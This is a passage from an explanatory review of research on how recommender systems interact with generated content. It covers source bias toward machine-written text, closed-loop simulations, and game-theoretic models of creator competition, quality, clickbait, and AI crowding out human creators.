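The two kinds receive equal impressions when 1.1ⁿ = 9, so n = ln 9 / ln 1.1, or about 23 rounds. If the supply of generated items also grows by 5% a round relative to other content, and impressions grow in proportion to supply, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.1 × 1.05 = 1.155 each round. Generated items then pass half of all impressions after about 15 rounds.

| Round | Generated share, constant supply | Generated share, supply growing 5% a round |
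|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 15% | 19% |
| 10 | 22% | 32% |
| 15 | 32% | 49% |
| 20 | 43% | 66% |
| 30 | 66% | 89% |

These figures are very sensitive to the size of the advantage. At constant supply, the share of generated items would take 34 rounds to reach half with an advantage of 6.7%, the gain in clicks that Meta measured for AdLlama, and 221 rounds with an advantage of 1%. If generated items earned only 0.9 times as much engagement as others, their share would fall to about 1% after 23 rounds. Even with this disadvantage, their share would rise if their supply grew by more than about 11% a round.

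The model assumes that the advantage never changes, that no other rule affects the feed, and that impressions follow total engagement. Real recommenders instead predict how likely each user is to engage with each item. A good prediction model might detect a 10% advantage almost at once and act on it much faster than in the table, or it might show an item to so few people that it never detects the advantage. The length of a round is also arbitrary and could be the few minutes between Douyin's updates or a month.

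The growth could stop if people get bored with generated content. Suppose the engagement ratio falls steadily from 1.1 when generated content makes up 10% of impressions to 1.0 when it makes up 30%. With constant supply, the share then settles at 30%, where both kinds of content earn the same engagement. With supply growing by 5% a round, it settles at about 40%, where people engage with generated items roughly 5% less than with others. The advantage could also shrink because human producers copy whatever made the generated items successful.

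A diversity rule would stop the growth more abruptly. If the platform allowed generated items in at most one in four slots, their share would reach that limit in round 12 and stay there, though the platform would first have to know which items were generated. Platforms may sometimes have a commercial reason to dampen the loop. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues tested ways to do so on a large, real video recommender and found that showing people less potentially objectionable content could increase engagement by up to 2%.

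### Source bias

The initial advantage might come from users, who may enjoy some generated content more. It might also come from the ranking software, because some retrieval and ranking models tend to score machine-written text above equivalent human-written text, a tendency called source bias. *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reported this bias in neural retrievers, the models that many search systems use to match a query to documents by meaning rather than by shared keywords.

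Zhou, Dai and colleagues first described the problem for recommenders in *Source Echo Chamber* (May 2024), which they later revised as *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias*. They took Amazon products in three categories (health, beauty and sports) and asked language models to rewrite each product description without changing its meaning. They then trained recommenders on the original descriptions and tested them on a mixture of originals and rewrites. In each test, they took the product that a user went on to review and compared how high the recommender ranked it with its original description and with the rewrite.

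The test covered 24 combinations of four recommenders, two text-reading models and three product categories. When ChatGPT wrote the rewrites, they ranked higher than the originals in 21 of the combinations. In the most lopsided case, the rewrites scored 52.7 on a standard measure of ranking in the top five, and the originals scored 34.9. Human annotators compared the two versions for a sample of 150 products and showed no clear preference, so better writing probably doesn't explain the gap.

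Zhou and colleagues then closed the loop. Simulated users clicked on recommendations, the recommender retrained on those clicks, and the cycle repeated ten times. The chance that a user looked at the item in position k was

P(look | position k) = k^(−η)

where a larger η means that attention falls off faster down the list. The preference for machine-written text grew with each round before levelling off. It emerged even in models for beauty products that had started with a slight preference for human text. The recommendations also became less accurate.

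In this test, Zhou and colleagues used an extreme setting. They set η to infinity, so users looked only at the top item and even a slight preference for rewrites could dominate the next round of training data. But they found similar results with three other models of clicking. The producers in this experiment never adapted, since every product kept the same two descriptions throughout.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a remedy in simulation. During training, they penalised any difference between the recommender's scores for a description and for a language model's rewrite of it. This kept human and AI-generated text in balance, whereas earlier remedies had overcorrected until human text dominated. The platform does not need to know who wrote each description, because the language model rewrites every one in the training data.

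Later work on search suggests that source bias comes largely from training data. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Five had been trained on passages that people had marked as relevant to a query, and these favoured machine-written text on every dataset, although nine of the 70 differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results, and one of them, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 datasets.

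Huang and colleagues then trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries with marked passages. All three shifted towards machine-written text. On a scale from −1 (only machine-written text at the top) to +1 (only human text), SimCSE's score on MS MARCO fell from +0.384 to −0.053.

Their explanation is that passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and to use slightly more specific words, and that machine rewrites share both features. A retriever can therefore learn to treat these features as signs of relevance. This is plausible, but the features they measured explain very little by themselves. The correlation between a passage's score and its perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for a language model to predict, was at most 0.033 in size, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

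*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also traces the bias to training and finds that perplexity does not adequately explain it. Training on one set of human-written text, NQ320K, pushed retrievers towards human text, while training on another, SciFact, had no consistent effect. Most important for the feedback loop, training on machine-written text reliably strengthened the preference for it. Older search methods that match keywords show no uniform preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

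Some models show source bias, but not all do, and it can fade. On a social media feed, it would probably matter most soon after a producer uploads an item, when the recommender has only the content to use. All of these experiments used public text datasets rather than live feeds. The title experiment on an Asian short-video platform gives some reason to doubt that the effect is large in practice. If that platform's recommender had strongly favoured machine-written text, AI titles should have helped news and how-to videos too, but those videos lost valid watches.

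### What closed-loop simulations have found

Few researchers can retrain a real platform's recommender for months, so most of the evidence comes from closed-loop simulations, which retrain the recommender on the behaviour that its own recommendations produced. Of 347 papers that Stoecker and colleagues screened, only 24 tested a remedy for bias over repeated retraining or in a live experiment.

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated an online shop. They began with the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers, covering 1,561 product categories, and retrained seven kinds of recommender every month for 24 simulated months. For each purchase, a customer followed the recommender with a set probability and otherwise chose by a formula based on habit and popularity. The shop had no producers and its catalogue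 never changed, so the results show the effects of retraining when nobody adapts products to the recommender.

As customers relied more on recommendations, each customer's purchases became more evenly spread across items. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (perfectly even) towards 1 (everything goes to one item), fell by 11% to 35% for individual customers. But with most of the recommenders, demand across the whole shop became more concentrated.

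These results are compatible. Suppose one person buys mostly dog food and another mostly printer ink. If a recommender gets both to buy vitamins, each person's shopping becomes more varied, but the two become more alike and vitamins take a larger share of sales. One recommender, LightGCN, ended up suggesting only the 20 most popular items, and similarity between customers rose by as much as 110%. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the study, was the exception. When customers relied on it completely, overall demand was about as concentrated as with no recommender, and customers became up to 33% less alike.

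The gain in individual variety comes partly from how the simulation was set up. Customers choosing for themselves drew 40% of their options from things they had already bought, so almost any outside suggestion would broaden their shopping. But Lee and Hosanagar had also found, in a 2018 experiment on a real retail site, that individual purchases became broader while collective ones narrowed, which makes this result more credible than most findings from simulations.

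Li, Shao and Lyu (2026), in *CoSimRec*, tested whether a group of coordinated accounts can push content into other people's feeds. They simulated 200 users and 1,000 items, 40 of them targeted by the campaign, and ran each test for 30 steps. The coordinated accounts interacted with the target items 1,120 times in total. The table shows the target items' share of ordinary users' recommendations minus their share in an identical run without the campaign, in percentage points.

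| Source of data | Random ranking | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by popularity, user interests and other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (MIND) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music (LastFM) | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

Coordination gained nothing under random ranking because the recommender did not use the fake activity. Under popularity ranking, the campaign took nearly half of all recommendations in the music data. That figure depends on the small audience, and the effect shrank when Li and colleagues raised the number of users to 500 and then 1,000 without enlarging the campaign. A more sophisticated recommender, LightGCN, was also harder to manipulate. In a separate test on film data, fake profiles had essentially no effect on it below an injection rate of about 20%, and at 25% they gained only about 3.5 percentage points.

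Li and colleagues also tested several defences. Penalising items that attracted suspiciously synchronised activity reduced the campaign's reach in every setting, but the simulation assumed that the platform could detect such activity without error. Diversifying the lists often made no difference and sometimes increased the campaign's share, because it changed the competing items without lowering the targets' scores. The simulated campaign did not adapt to what worked. The study did not specifically involve generated content, though an operation like Doublespeed, with thousands of accounts, could presumably supply both the posts and the fake early interest.

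*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a platform where producers adapt. Some producers received three-day plans from GPT-4, which suggested themes, hashtags and captions based on their recent results and current trends. The rest followed a fixed template. The researchers varied the share of producers with GPT-4 plans from none to all over 48 runs. The ranking formula stayed the same, but its inputs changed as simulated users watched, skipped and liked videos.

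Average watch time was almost the same with the planner (9.67 seconds) as without it (9.68). Revenue from viewers' gifts rose by 3.6%, from 5,491 to 5,690 virtual coins. Inequality fell slightly, as the Gini coefficient dropped from 0.953 to 0.942 for views and from 0.624 to 0.584 for gifts. The revenue gain is smaller than the standard deviations between runs (353 and 484), so it could be chance. But the planner's average seems to include runs in which no creator used it, which would make any real effect look smaller.

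The flat watch time is weak evidence about how AI advice works on real platforms. In a separate test, replacing template captions with ones from a language model changed watch time by less than 1%, because captions barely affect viewing in this simulator. Real creators can use a plan to improve a video's opening seconds, but in the simulator a video's hook depends on its type and creator.

The effect was larger when the platform itself used GPT-4 to predict trends and promoted videos accordingly. Watch time rose by 1.3% compared with no intervention, and views became concentrated on far fewer videos, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.886 to 0.964.

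The fourth simulation changed the recommender rather than the content. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional recommenders with "generative" ones, which do not create content. A conventional recommender scores each item directly, while a generative one gives each existing item a short sequence of codes and predicts the next item one code at a time. The codes run from broad to specific, like a library shelf mark that goes from subject to exact book.

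Yang and colleagues simulated users with an 8-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-8B. They gave it the purchase histories of about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys, and had it play each buyer. In each of 15 rounds, every simulated user saw five products and picked one, and then the recommender retrained. The catalogue was fixed and no producers took part. In the table, overlap is the number of products on both of two users' lists divided by the number on either list, averaged across pairs of users.

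| Recommender | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini for toys, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Conventional | 22.3% | 5.0% | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Conventional | 13.8% | 3.7% | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 10.8% | 1.4% | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 6.4% | 5.7% | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing what people see. Their results for office products support this, but their results for toys support it only partly. For toys, OneRec ended with the most overlap between users, and both generative recommenders concentrated exposure more than the conventional ones from the first round to the last. Recommendations also narrowed within the generative systems. For office products, TIGER's ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of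 recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last, so most users were getting recommendations from a few broad regions of the catalogue, even if they saw different products within them.

### What simulated users can stand in for

Language models are convenient test users because, unlike a formula that simulates clicks, they can read a product description and give a reason for choosing it, and they can do this thousands of times. There is some evidence that their choices can match people's. In El and Zou's test of sales text, human readers and the simulated audience had almost the same preference.

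But that test covered a single choice between two texts. In a closed loop, errors can build up because each simulated choice becomes training data for the next round. Yang and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated users against real behaviour, and ran each setting only once. They acknowledge that the results may not reflect how severe narrowing is in reality. The simulated users also had to pick one of the five products every time, whereas a real person bored with similar products could close the app, which might stop the loop.

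Small changes to simulated users can affect results more than the policy being studied. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their users' template personas with ones written by a language model, average watch time fell by about 16%. This was more than ten times the effect of the platform's trend forecasting, the policy they set out to evaluate.

Replacing language models with formulas does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues fitted a click model to real news data, and its AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When they replaced part of their formula for user responses with a language model, the ranking of the candidate items changed. Their main measure is less affected by such errors because it counts what the recommender shows rather than what users do with it. However, users' responses still affect later rankings.

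A language model simulating a user may also respond to machine-written text differently from a person. If it favoured such text, as some retrievers do, the simulation would give generated content more engagement than real users might, and retraining the recommender would then compound that advantage. Researchers would need to check whether their simulated users match people in this preference before trusting any forecast of how far generated content will spread.

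These simulations are more useful for comparing recommenders under the same assumptions than for predicting how much will change or when. Their most credible result is that repeated retraining tends to concentrate attention on fewer items. This happened whether formulas or language models simulated the users, and it fits Lee and Hosanagar's experiment with real shoppers. The advantage of generative recommenders is much less certain, since it partly reversed between office products and toys.

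None of the four simulations includes producers who train their generators on audience response while the recommender retrains on the same users. The short-video simulation comes closest, but its simulated creators only change their plans, without retraining their generators. Theorists avoid simulating every step by looking for an equilibrium, a state in which no producer gains by changing what it makes, given what the others make and how the recommender ranks.

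## What ranking by engagement rewards when creators respond

Theorists find an equilibrium by specifying what producers earn, what their content costs and how the recommender ranks it, then working out what content each producer would make once rivals have responded. Most of these models leave out generative AI. In the models that include production costs, better content costs more to make. The models give different results on whether content gets worse when attention tricks become cheaper, mostly because their assumptions differ about how producers get paid and when viewers leave.

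### A small model of quality and tricks

Suppose a post has quality q, which viewers value, and attention tricks t, such as a misleading thumbnail or an insult that provokes replies. The recommender can't distinguish the two, so it scores the post q + t. Quality takes effort q² and tricks take effort t²/k, so each additional unit of either takes more effort than the last. Tricks take less effort when k is larger.

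In one version, the platform pays a fixed rate w for every point of score, much as some bonus programmes pay per view. The producer's profit is

w(q + t) − q² − t²/k

A little more quality earns w per unit and costs 2q, so the producer stops at q = w/2. By the same reasoning, the producer sets the level of tricks at t = kw/2. When tricks are cheaper, the producer uses more of them, but quality stays at w/2.

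In another version, identical producers compete for a single slot worth V. If the leading post cost less than V, a rival could profitably spend slightly more and take the slot, so spending rises until it uses up the slot's value. The cheapest way to reach any given score is to set t = kq, which makes the total cost (1 + k)q². Setting this equal to V gives

q = √(V/(1 + k))

The table uses V = 100 and a pay rate of 14.14 so that quality is the same in both versions when k = 1.

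| Competition | k | Quality | Tricks | Score | Producer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay per point | 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 200 |
| Fixed pay per point | 9 | 7.1 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 1,000 |
| One slot | 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 100 |
| One slot | 9 | 3.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 | 100 |

When k rises from 1 to 9 in the contest for one slot, quality falls by about 55% while the winning score more than doubles. A platform that looked only at the score would think its content had improved. Producers have to match their rivals' tricks, but the prize that covers their spending is fixed, so the share of spending that goes to quality drops from a half to a tenth.

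The contest is slightly more complicated than this, because losing producers have also paid for their posts and nobody would reliably spend the full V. If there are two producers, each spends a random amount between 0 and V, with every amount equally likely. But quality is 55% lower at every level of spending, so the comparison still holds.

Whether tricks displace quality therefore depends on the form of the competition. But a fixed rate protects quality only because the platform pays out five times as much. If the platform held each producer's revenue at 200, it would have to cut the rate to 6.3 when k reached 9, and quality would fall to 3.2, just as in the contest. Music services that divide a common pool by share of streams are close to this case. Viewers' time is also limited, so most feeds probably resemble the contest more than the open-ended bonus.

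### When viewers can leave

Viewers in the small model accept whatever ranks first. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) allows viewers to leave, which reverses the main result.

In their game, two or more creators each make one item and choose its quality and its level of tricks. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so at a lower cost. Viewers like quality, dislike tricks, and skip any item that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The recommender shows each viewer the most engaging item they would accept. A creator earns 1 if its item is shown and bears the cost of making it either way.

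In the paper's main example, a viewer's benefit is

quality − tricks/T + a

where T is the viewer's tolerance for tricks and a is the value of an item made with no effort at all. If T = 2 and a = 1, the viewer accepts four units of tricks only if quality is at least 1, and six units only if it is at least 2. A creator who wants to use more tricks must therefore add quality to keep the viewer. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all viewers are alike and tricks cost something, items with more tricks have at least as much quality in equilibrium. An excellent film with a garish thumbnail fits this pattern.

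They looked for the same pattern in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. They measured tricks by how angry readers rated a post's author to be, and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a form of engagement, so this may only mean that angry posts attract likes.

Surprisingly, the paper proves that when viewers are identical, the average quality of what they consume falls as tricks become more expensive. Creators have to use tricks to compete, so when tricks cost more, they have less left to spend on quality. Suppose T = 1 and a = 0, so that viewers accept an item only if its quality at least equals its tricks. A unit of quality costs 1 and a unit of tricks costs γ < 1. A creator trying to win will use as many tricks as viewers tolerate, so an item of quality q costs (1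 + γ)q. Nobody will spend more than the prize of 1, so quality can be at most 1/(1 + γ). This limit is 1 if tricks are free and 0.67 if they cost half as much as quality.

In the small model, by contrast, producers raise their scores with tricks instead of quality, and no viewers leave. Which model fits a real feed depends on whether viewers notice tricks and leave in time. Immorlica and colleagues assume that viewers can judge an item perfectly before consuming it, but people discover that a thumbnail was misleading only after they click, and someone provoked into an angry reply has already added to the score. Still, viewers do seem to have a limited tolerance for clickbait, as Lischka and Garz found with German news outlets on Facebook. Easy tricks probably displace quality until viewers start to leave, and after that producers have to invest in quality to keep them.

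In this model, higher quality doesn't make viewers happier, because creators add tricks until viewers are nearly indifferent between watching and leaving. If all viewers are alike and effortless content has some value to them (a is positive), engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations. For example, when tricks take no effort, viewers get a benefit of 0 under engagement ranking. Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to use tricks, so viewers get a benefit of a.

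This model is unusually favorable to random recommendations because its items have no subject, so a random feed can't show viewers topics that don't interest them. If content made without effort has no value to viewers, both systems give them nothing. When viewers differ in their tolerance for tricks, either system can do better.

Differences between viewers can also make engagement ranking produce less engagement than ranking by quality. If there are N sufficiently distinct levels of tolerance, each creator must aim at one and can expect to win only about 1/N of the audience, so it isn't worth investing much. In one such case, where tricks are free, the average quality consumed is at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 under ranking by quality. If viewers are all alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

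Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, because creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them. This advice follows from the theorem about identical viewers. But in their example with varied viewers, quality can collapse even when tricks take no effort, so publishing the formula may not help much. Ranking by quality directly would require a way to measure it, such as surveys.

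A platform might also promote poor content deliberately. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) model a platform that earns money from advertising and uses exposure to motivate creators. Its most profitable algorithm recommends some items that leave viewers worse off, because the exposure encourages people to produce more and the extra content attracts more attention. This happens even when the platform has complete information, so better measurement alone would not stop it.

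### Broad appeal or a niche

Producers also choose whom to make content for. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) studies this choice, leaving out quality and production costs.

In their "exposure game", a recommender describes each user and each item by a list of numbers, which amounts to a direction in a space of tastes. An item scores higher with a user if it points in a similar direction. The chance that user c sees item i is

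P(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where sᵢ is the item's score with that user and the sum covers all competing items. The formula, known as softmax, gives better items more exposure without giving them everything. The temperature τ controls how evenly it spreads exposure. If two videos score 1.0 and 0.8, the better one gets 55% of exposure at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.1 and practically all of it at τ = 0.01.

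Platforms sometimes raise τ to explore, showing items they are unsure about so they can learn from the response. Too much exploration can discourage unusual creators, although one might expect it to help them. Hron and colleagues prove that if τ is high enough, it is very nearly an equilibrium for every creator to make the same thing, aimed at the average user. Exposure then depends so little on taste that a specialist in restoring knives cannot rely on reaching people who care about knives, and mild appeal to everyone attracts more exposure. At low τ, creators find a group of users and position themselves to defend it against the nearest rival.

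They also computed approximate equilibria using preferences learned from 943 users' film ratings and 13,698 users' music listening. At a temperature of τ = 1, the creators converged on the same content, whether there were 10 or 100 of them. At lower temperatures, some still copied each other, but in smaller groups.

The theorem does not mean that every kind of exploration makes content more alike, because τ in the model combines deliberate exploration with everything else that spreads attention, including users' own unpredictability. A platform that gave new items a short trial and then mostly showed the highest-ranked ones would create different incentives. Hron and colleagues also assume that creators are equally skilled, know what users like and have full control over how the recommender represents their work. They call this last assumption perhaps the least realistic.

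Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, bring back quality and its cost. Each producer chooses a level of quality and a genre, which is again a direction in the space of tastes. The recommender shows each user only the best item for them. An item of quality Q costs Q^β to produce, so doubling quality multiplies the cost by 2^β.

Suppose two equally large groups have no tastes in common. Content that serves one group at level 1 costs 1. Content that serves both at level 1 has quality √2, measured as Euclidean length, so it costs (√2)^β = 2^(β/2). Reaching twice the audience therefore costs twice as much if β = 2, but four times as much if β = 4, in which case producers do better by specialising.

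Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that for two equal groups, producers specialise once β exceeds

β* = 2/(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the groups' tastes.

| Angle between tastes | Threshold β* |
|---|---|
| 90° (nothing in common) | 2 |
| 60° | 4 |
| 45° | 6.8 |
| 30° | 14.9 |

The more alike the groups are, the more steeply costs must rise before producers stop trying to serve both and specialise in one. The number of producers doesn't affect this threshold, but the recommender's design seems to matter. In calculations on film ratings, producers were more likely to specialise when the recommender described each user with more numbers, because the extra numbers captured finer differences between users.

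Specialisation can also let producers keep some profit, because they don't have to spend everything they earn on competing for attention. When everyone makes the same genre, competition reduces profit to zero, as in the contest for one slot. When producers specialise, with two producers, two users with unrelated tastes and β = 4, each producer wins one user on average and spends 0.5, leaving a profit of 0.5.

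This model leaves out tricks, though, and gives all producers the same costs. It also assumes the recommender has perfect information about everyone's tastes. A recommender that treated engagement as a measure of taste might help producers specialise in whatever annoys each group most.

### Why producers may never settle

An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if one exists and producers can reach it. In a pure equilibrium each producer makes one choice, while in a mixed equilibrium each chooses at random with fixed probabilities or makes several items in those proportions. Hron and colleagues prove that their game always has a mixed equilibrium but may have no pure one. Jagadeesan and colleagues' game never has a pure one, because a producer tied with a rival can always win by making something slightly better.

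Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, give an example with two publishers competing for the top search result. Each chooses a position between 0 and 1. Both would prefer to publish at 0, but users want 1, and the publisher closer to 1 gets all the exposure. In one version, a publisher's payoff is its chance of winning minus a penalty equal to the square of its position.

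If both creators start at 0, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. One then moves to 0.1, wins the whole prize and gets a payoff of 0.99. The other responds by moving to 0.2 and gets 0.96. They keep overtaking each other until the leader reaches 1, where the cost equals the prize. The loser then does better by returning to 0, since even a tie at 1 would give it −0.5. The leader can now drop back to 0.1 and still win, so the race starts again.

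This is an example of better-response dynamics, in which producers change their content one at a time. Each change must improve that producer's payoff, but it need not be the best possible change. The process converges if it reaches a state where no producer can gain more than some tiny amount by changing again.

*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 simulations to test when this happens, each with five publishers and at most 1,000 rounds. The publishers compete for citations in answers written by an AI search system, but the paper's three rules for dividing credit could equally be used to divide exposure in a feed.

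| Rule for dividing credit | Result when the answer uses every document | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Closest document takes all | Rarely converged | None, and some games have no pure equilibrium |
| Softmax | Converged every time | None, and sharp versions can cycle forever |
| Linear shares | Converged every time | Always converges |

Under linear shares, a publisher's credit rises at a constant rate with the gap between its document's relevance and the average relevance of the others' documents. Dekel and colleagues prove that these games have a potential function, a single quantity that rises by exactly as much as a publisher's payoff whenever that publisher makes a profitable change. Since every profitable change raises this quantity, publishers can't cycle back to an earlier set of documents. The proof works only if the answer draws on every document. If the system first selects a few,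 as most real ones do, a small edit can push a document in or out of the selection, and publishers can cycle forever.

The linear rule gives publishers little reason to improve their documents, and it divides attention more evenly than any large feed does. With n publishers, each one's share of exposure has to stay between 0 and 2/n, so if there are 100, even a perfect document gets at most 2%.

Failing to converge may also matter less than it sounds. In one of Dekel and colleagues' examples, the answer is the average of three documents, and the document closest to it gets all the credit. If the documents start at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the first publisher moves to 0.65, halfway between the other two, which makes its document exactly equal to the new average. The second then moves to 0.675, the third to 0.6625, and the moves never stop. Each move wins all the credit, yet the documents all approach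 0.667. The winner keeps changing, but after a few rounds a reader would hardly notice any difference in the content.

A stable rule is not always better for users, either. In most of Dekel and colleagues' simulations, giving everything to the closest document produced the most relevant answers and citations, although it was the least stable rule. In the earlier search model, however, Madmon and colleagues found that well-chosen versions of softmax served users better than a contest for the top result.

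Competition for first place can reach a stable outcome if producers have a limited set of choices. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018) let authors choose from a fixed list of topics, and each author's quality on each topic is also fixed. In their example, three topics attract 50%, 30% and 20% of readers. Two equally good authors both write about the second topic and get 15% each. One switches to the first topic and gets 50%, leaving the other with 30%, and neither can gain by moving again. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that any sequence of switches must end if each one gains readers for the author who makes it.

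The difference is that these authors can't outdo a rival by improving an article slightly. Real producers choose from a list of topics, but they also make small improvements. Their choice between making videos about knives or cats could settle down, while the opening three seconds can always be a little more gripping. Producers who test many generated variants compete mostly through such small improvements, where winner-take-all ranking is least stable.

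Other changes to the rules also affect stability. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Madmon and colleagues (2026) simulated two ranking methods that deliberately vary the results, and publishers converged every time. But Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) prove in *Content Creation with Spillovers* that both winner-take-all and proportional sharing can lack a pure equilibrium when AI tools let creators benefit from each other's work.

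### Whether trial and error is enough

One objection to this theory is that creators don't calculate equilibria. Someone filming a knife restoration has never seen the list of numbers the recommender uses to represent the video, and doesn't know what rivals will upload tomorrow.

Hron and colleagues reply that creators don't need to. A small number of high-earning channels account for most of YouTube's traffic, and they have detailed audience figures and a strong financial reason to experiment. They can also copy rivals. In an earlier study of repeated search competitions, which Madmon and colleagues cite, publishers gradually made their documents more like those that had ranked highest in previous rounds.

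*On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024) makes this reply precise. A producer's regret is how much more it would have earned by making the best fixed choice in every round, given what its rivals did. If a channel earned $700 over 100 rounds and its best fixed choice, posting cat videos, would have earned $800, its regret is $100, or $1 a round. A producer is a "no-regret" learner if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. Many simple methods of gradual adjustment achieve this without predicting what rivals will do.

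The theorem covers rankings that give each publisher a share of exposure

shareᵢ = g(dᵢ) / Σⱼ g(dⱼ)

where dᵢ is the distance between a publisher's document and what users want, and g falls as distance grows. If g is concave, which here means that getting closer brings smaller and smaller gains in g, then no-regret learning leads to an equilibrium. More exactly, the average of each publisher's choices over time approaches one. Each publisher must also learn, after every round, which small changes to its document would have raised its payoff and by how much.

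These conditions are strict, and softmax, the rule in Hron and colleagues' model, doesn't meet them because its g curves the other way. Competition under softmax often settles down in simulations, but this theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. The theorem also guarantees convergence only on average, so a producer can keep alternating between two extremes that average out to a moderate position it never publishes.

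The theorem also assumes that the ranking rule and users' wants stay fixed while producers learn. A real recommender retrains on users' responses to the producers' content, so its ranking rule keeps changing as producers adapt to it. The guarantee doesn't cover this case.

In practice, success is also so uneven that someone who posts twice a week can hardly tell whether a video did well because of its new opening or by chance. An operation that posts a thousand variants is much more likely to find out. Through trial and error, large generative producers may therefore come closer to the behavior these models predict than the individual creators the theorists mostly had in mind.

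## What changes when content costs almost nothing to make

In most of the models so far, better items cost more to make, which limits what producers publish. Generative AI removes much of that limit, so since 2024 researchers have built models in which producers can publish some content at little or no cost. They ask how much generated content crowds out human creators, meaning that it reduces their output, audience or income. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how AI depends on human work and how well producers can control what it makes.

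### A contest between human creators and AI

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, built the first formal model of this competition. Each human creator i chooses an amount of work xᵢ on a topic, a number that combines quality and quantity. If s is the total for all human creators, the AI's output is

a × s^b

Here, a measures how efficiently the AI uses its training data, and b, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how quickly its output grows with human work. The AI learns only from human work, so it produces nothing if humans produce nothing. Attention divides as in a lottery, with each unit of content as a ticket:

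shareᵢ = xᵢ / (s + a × s^b)

A creator earns this share of the topic's traffic and bears the cost of the work. Traffic can also grow with human work, in proportion to s^d.

In the "exclusive" version of the game, the AI is a separate competitor that human creators can't use. Yao and colleagues prove that this version has exactly one equilibrium if b is at least as large as d, meaning that extra human work raises the AI's output at least as fast, in percentage terms, as it raises traffic. Creators reach this equilibrium under several standard methods of gradual adjustment, even if they see only their own earnings. Because a tiny improvement wins only slightly more attention, creators don't keep overtaking each other as they do in a winner-take-all contest.

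Suppose ten identical creators compete for traffic worth 100, each unit of work costs 1, and b = 1.

| a | Total human work | AI output | Human share of traffic | Profit per creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 90 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 10% | 0.1 |

All ten creators keep working, but when a = 9 they do a tenth as much work as before and make a tenth of the profit.

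Yao and colleagues also prove that in a large market, AI changes total human work by at most a constant factor, which depends on a but not on the number of creators. They call this symbiosis. But the factor is ten in the last row of the table, and few creators would call a 90% fall in human work symbiosis. They acknowledge that some individuals may fare much worse than the total.

No creator quits in the simulations, partly because the model has no fixed costs. The cost of doing an amount of work x is proportional to x^1.5, so the first few minutes cost almost nothing and every creator does at least a little. Someone who has to pay rent out of this income might quit much sooner.

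### When every creator can use the AI

In the "inclusive" version, each creator either works by hand or publishes AI output, which costs nothing to make. If everyone chose AI, the AI would have no human work to draw on and nothing to offer, so at least one creator always has a reason to work by hand, though there may be very few who do.

Suppose again that traffic is worth 100, each unit of work costs 1 and all creators are identical. Each AI user can produce 1% as much as all the humans combined (a = 0.01 and b = 1).

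| Creators in total | Most who can work by hand | Total human work | AI's share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 47 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 91% |

Without AI, total human work would be about 100 in both cases. The limit of ten comes from competition among the humans. If k people work by hand, each wins 1/k of the human traffic, but the effort of competing offsets all but 1/k² of it. An AI user gets 1% as much traffic as all the humans combined, with no effort. With eleven humans, each would keep 1/121, which is less than 1%, so one of them would do better by switching to AI.

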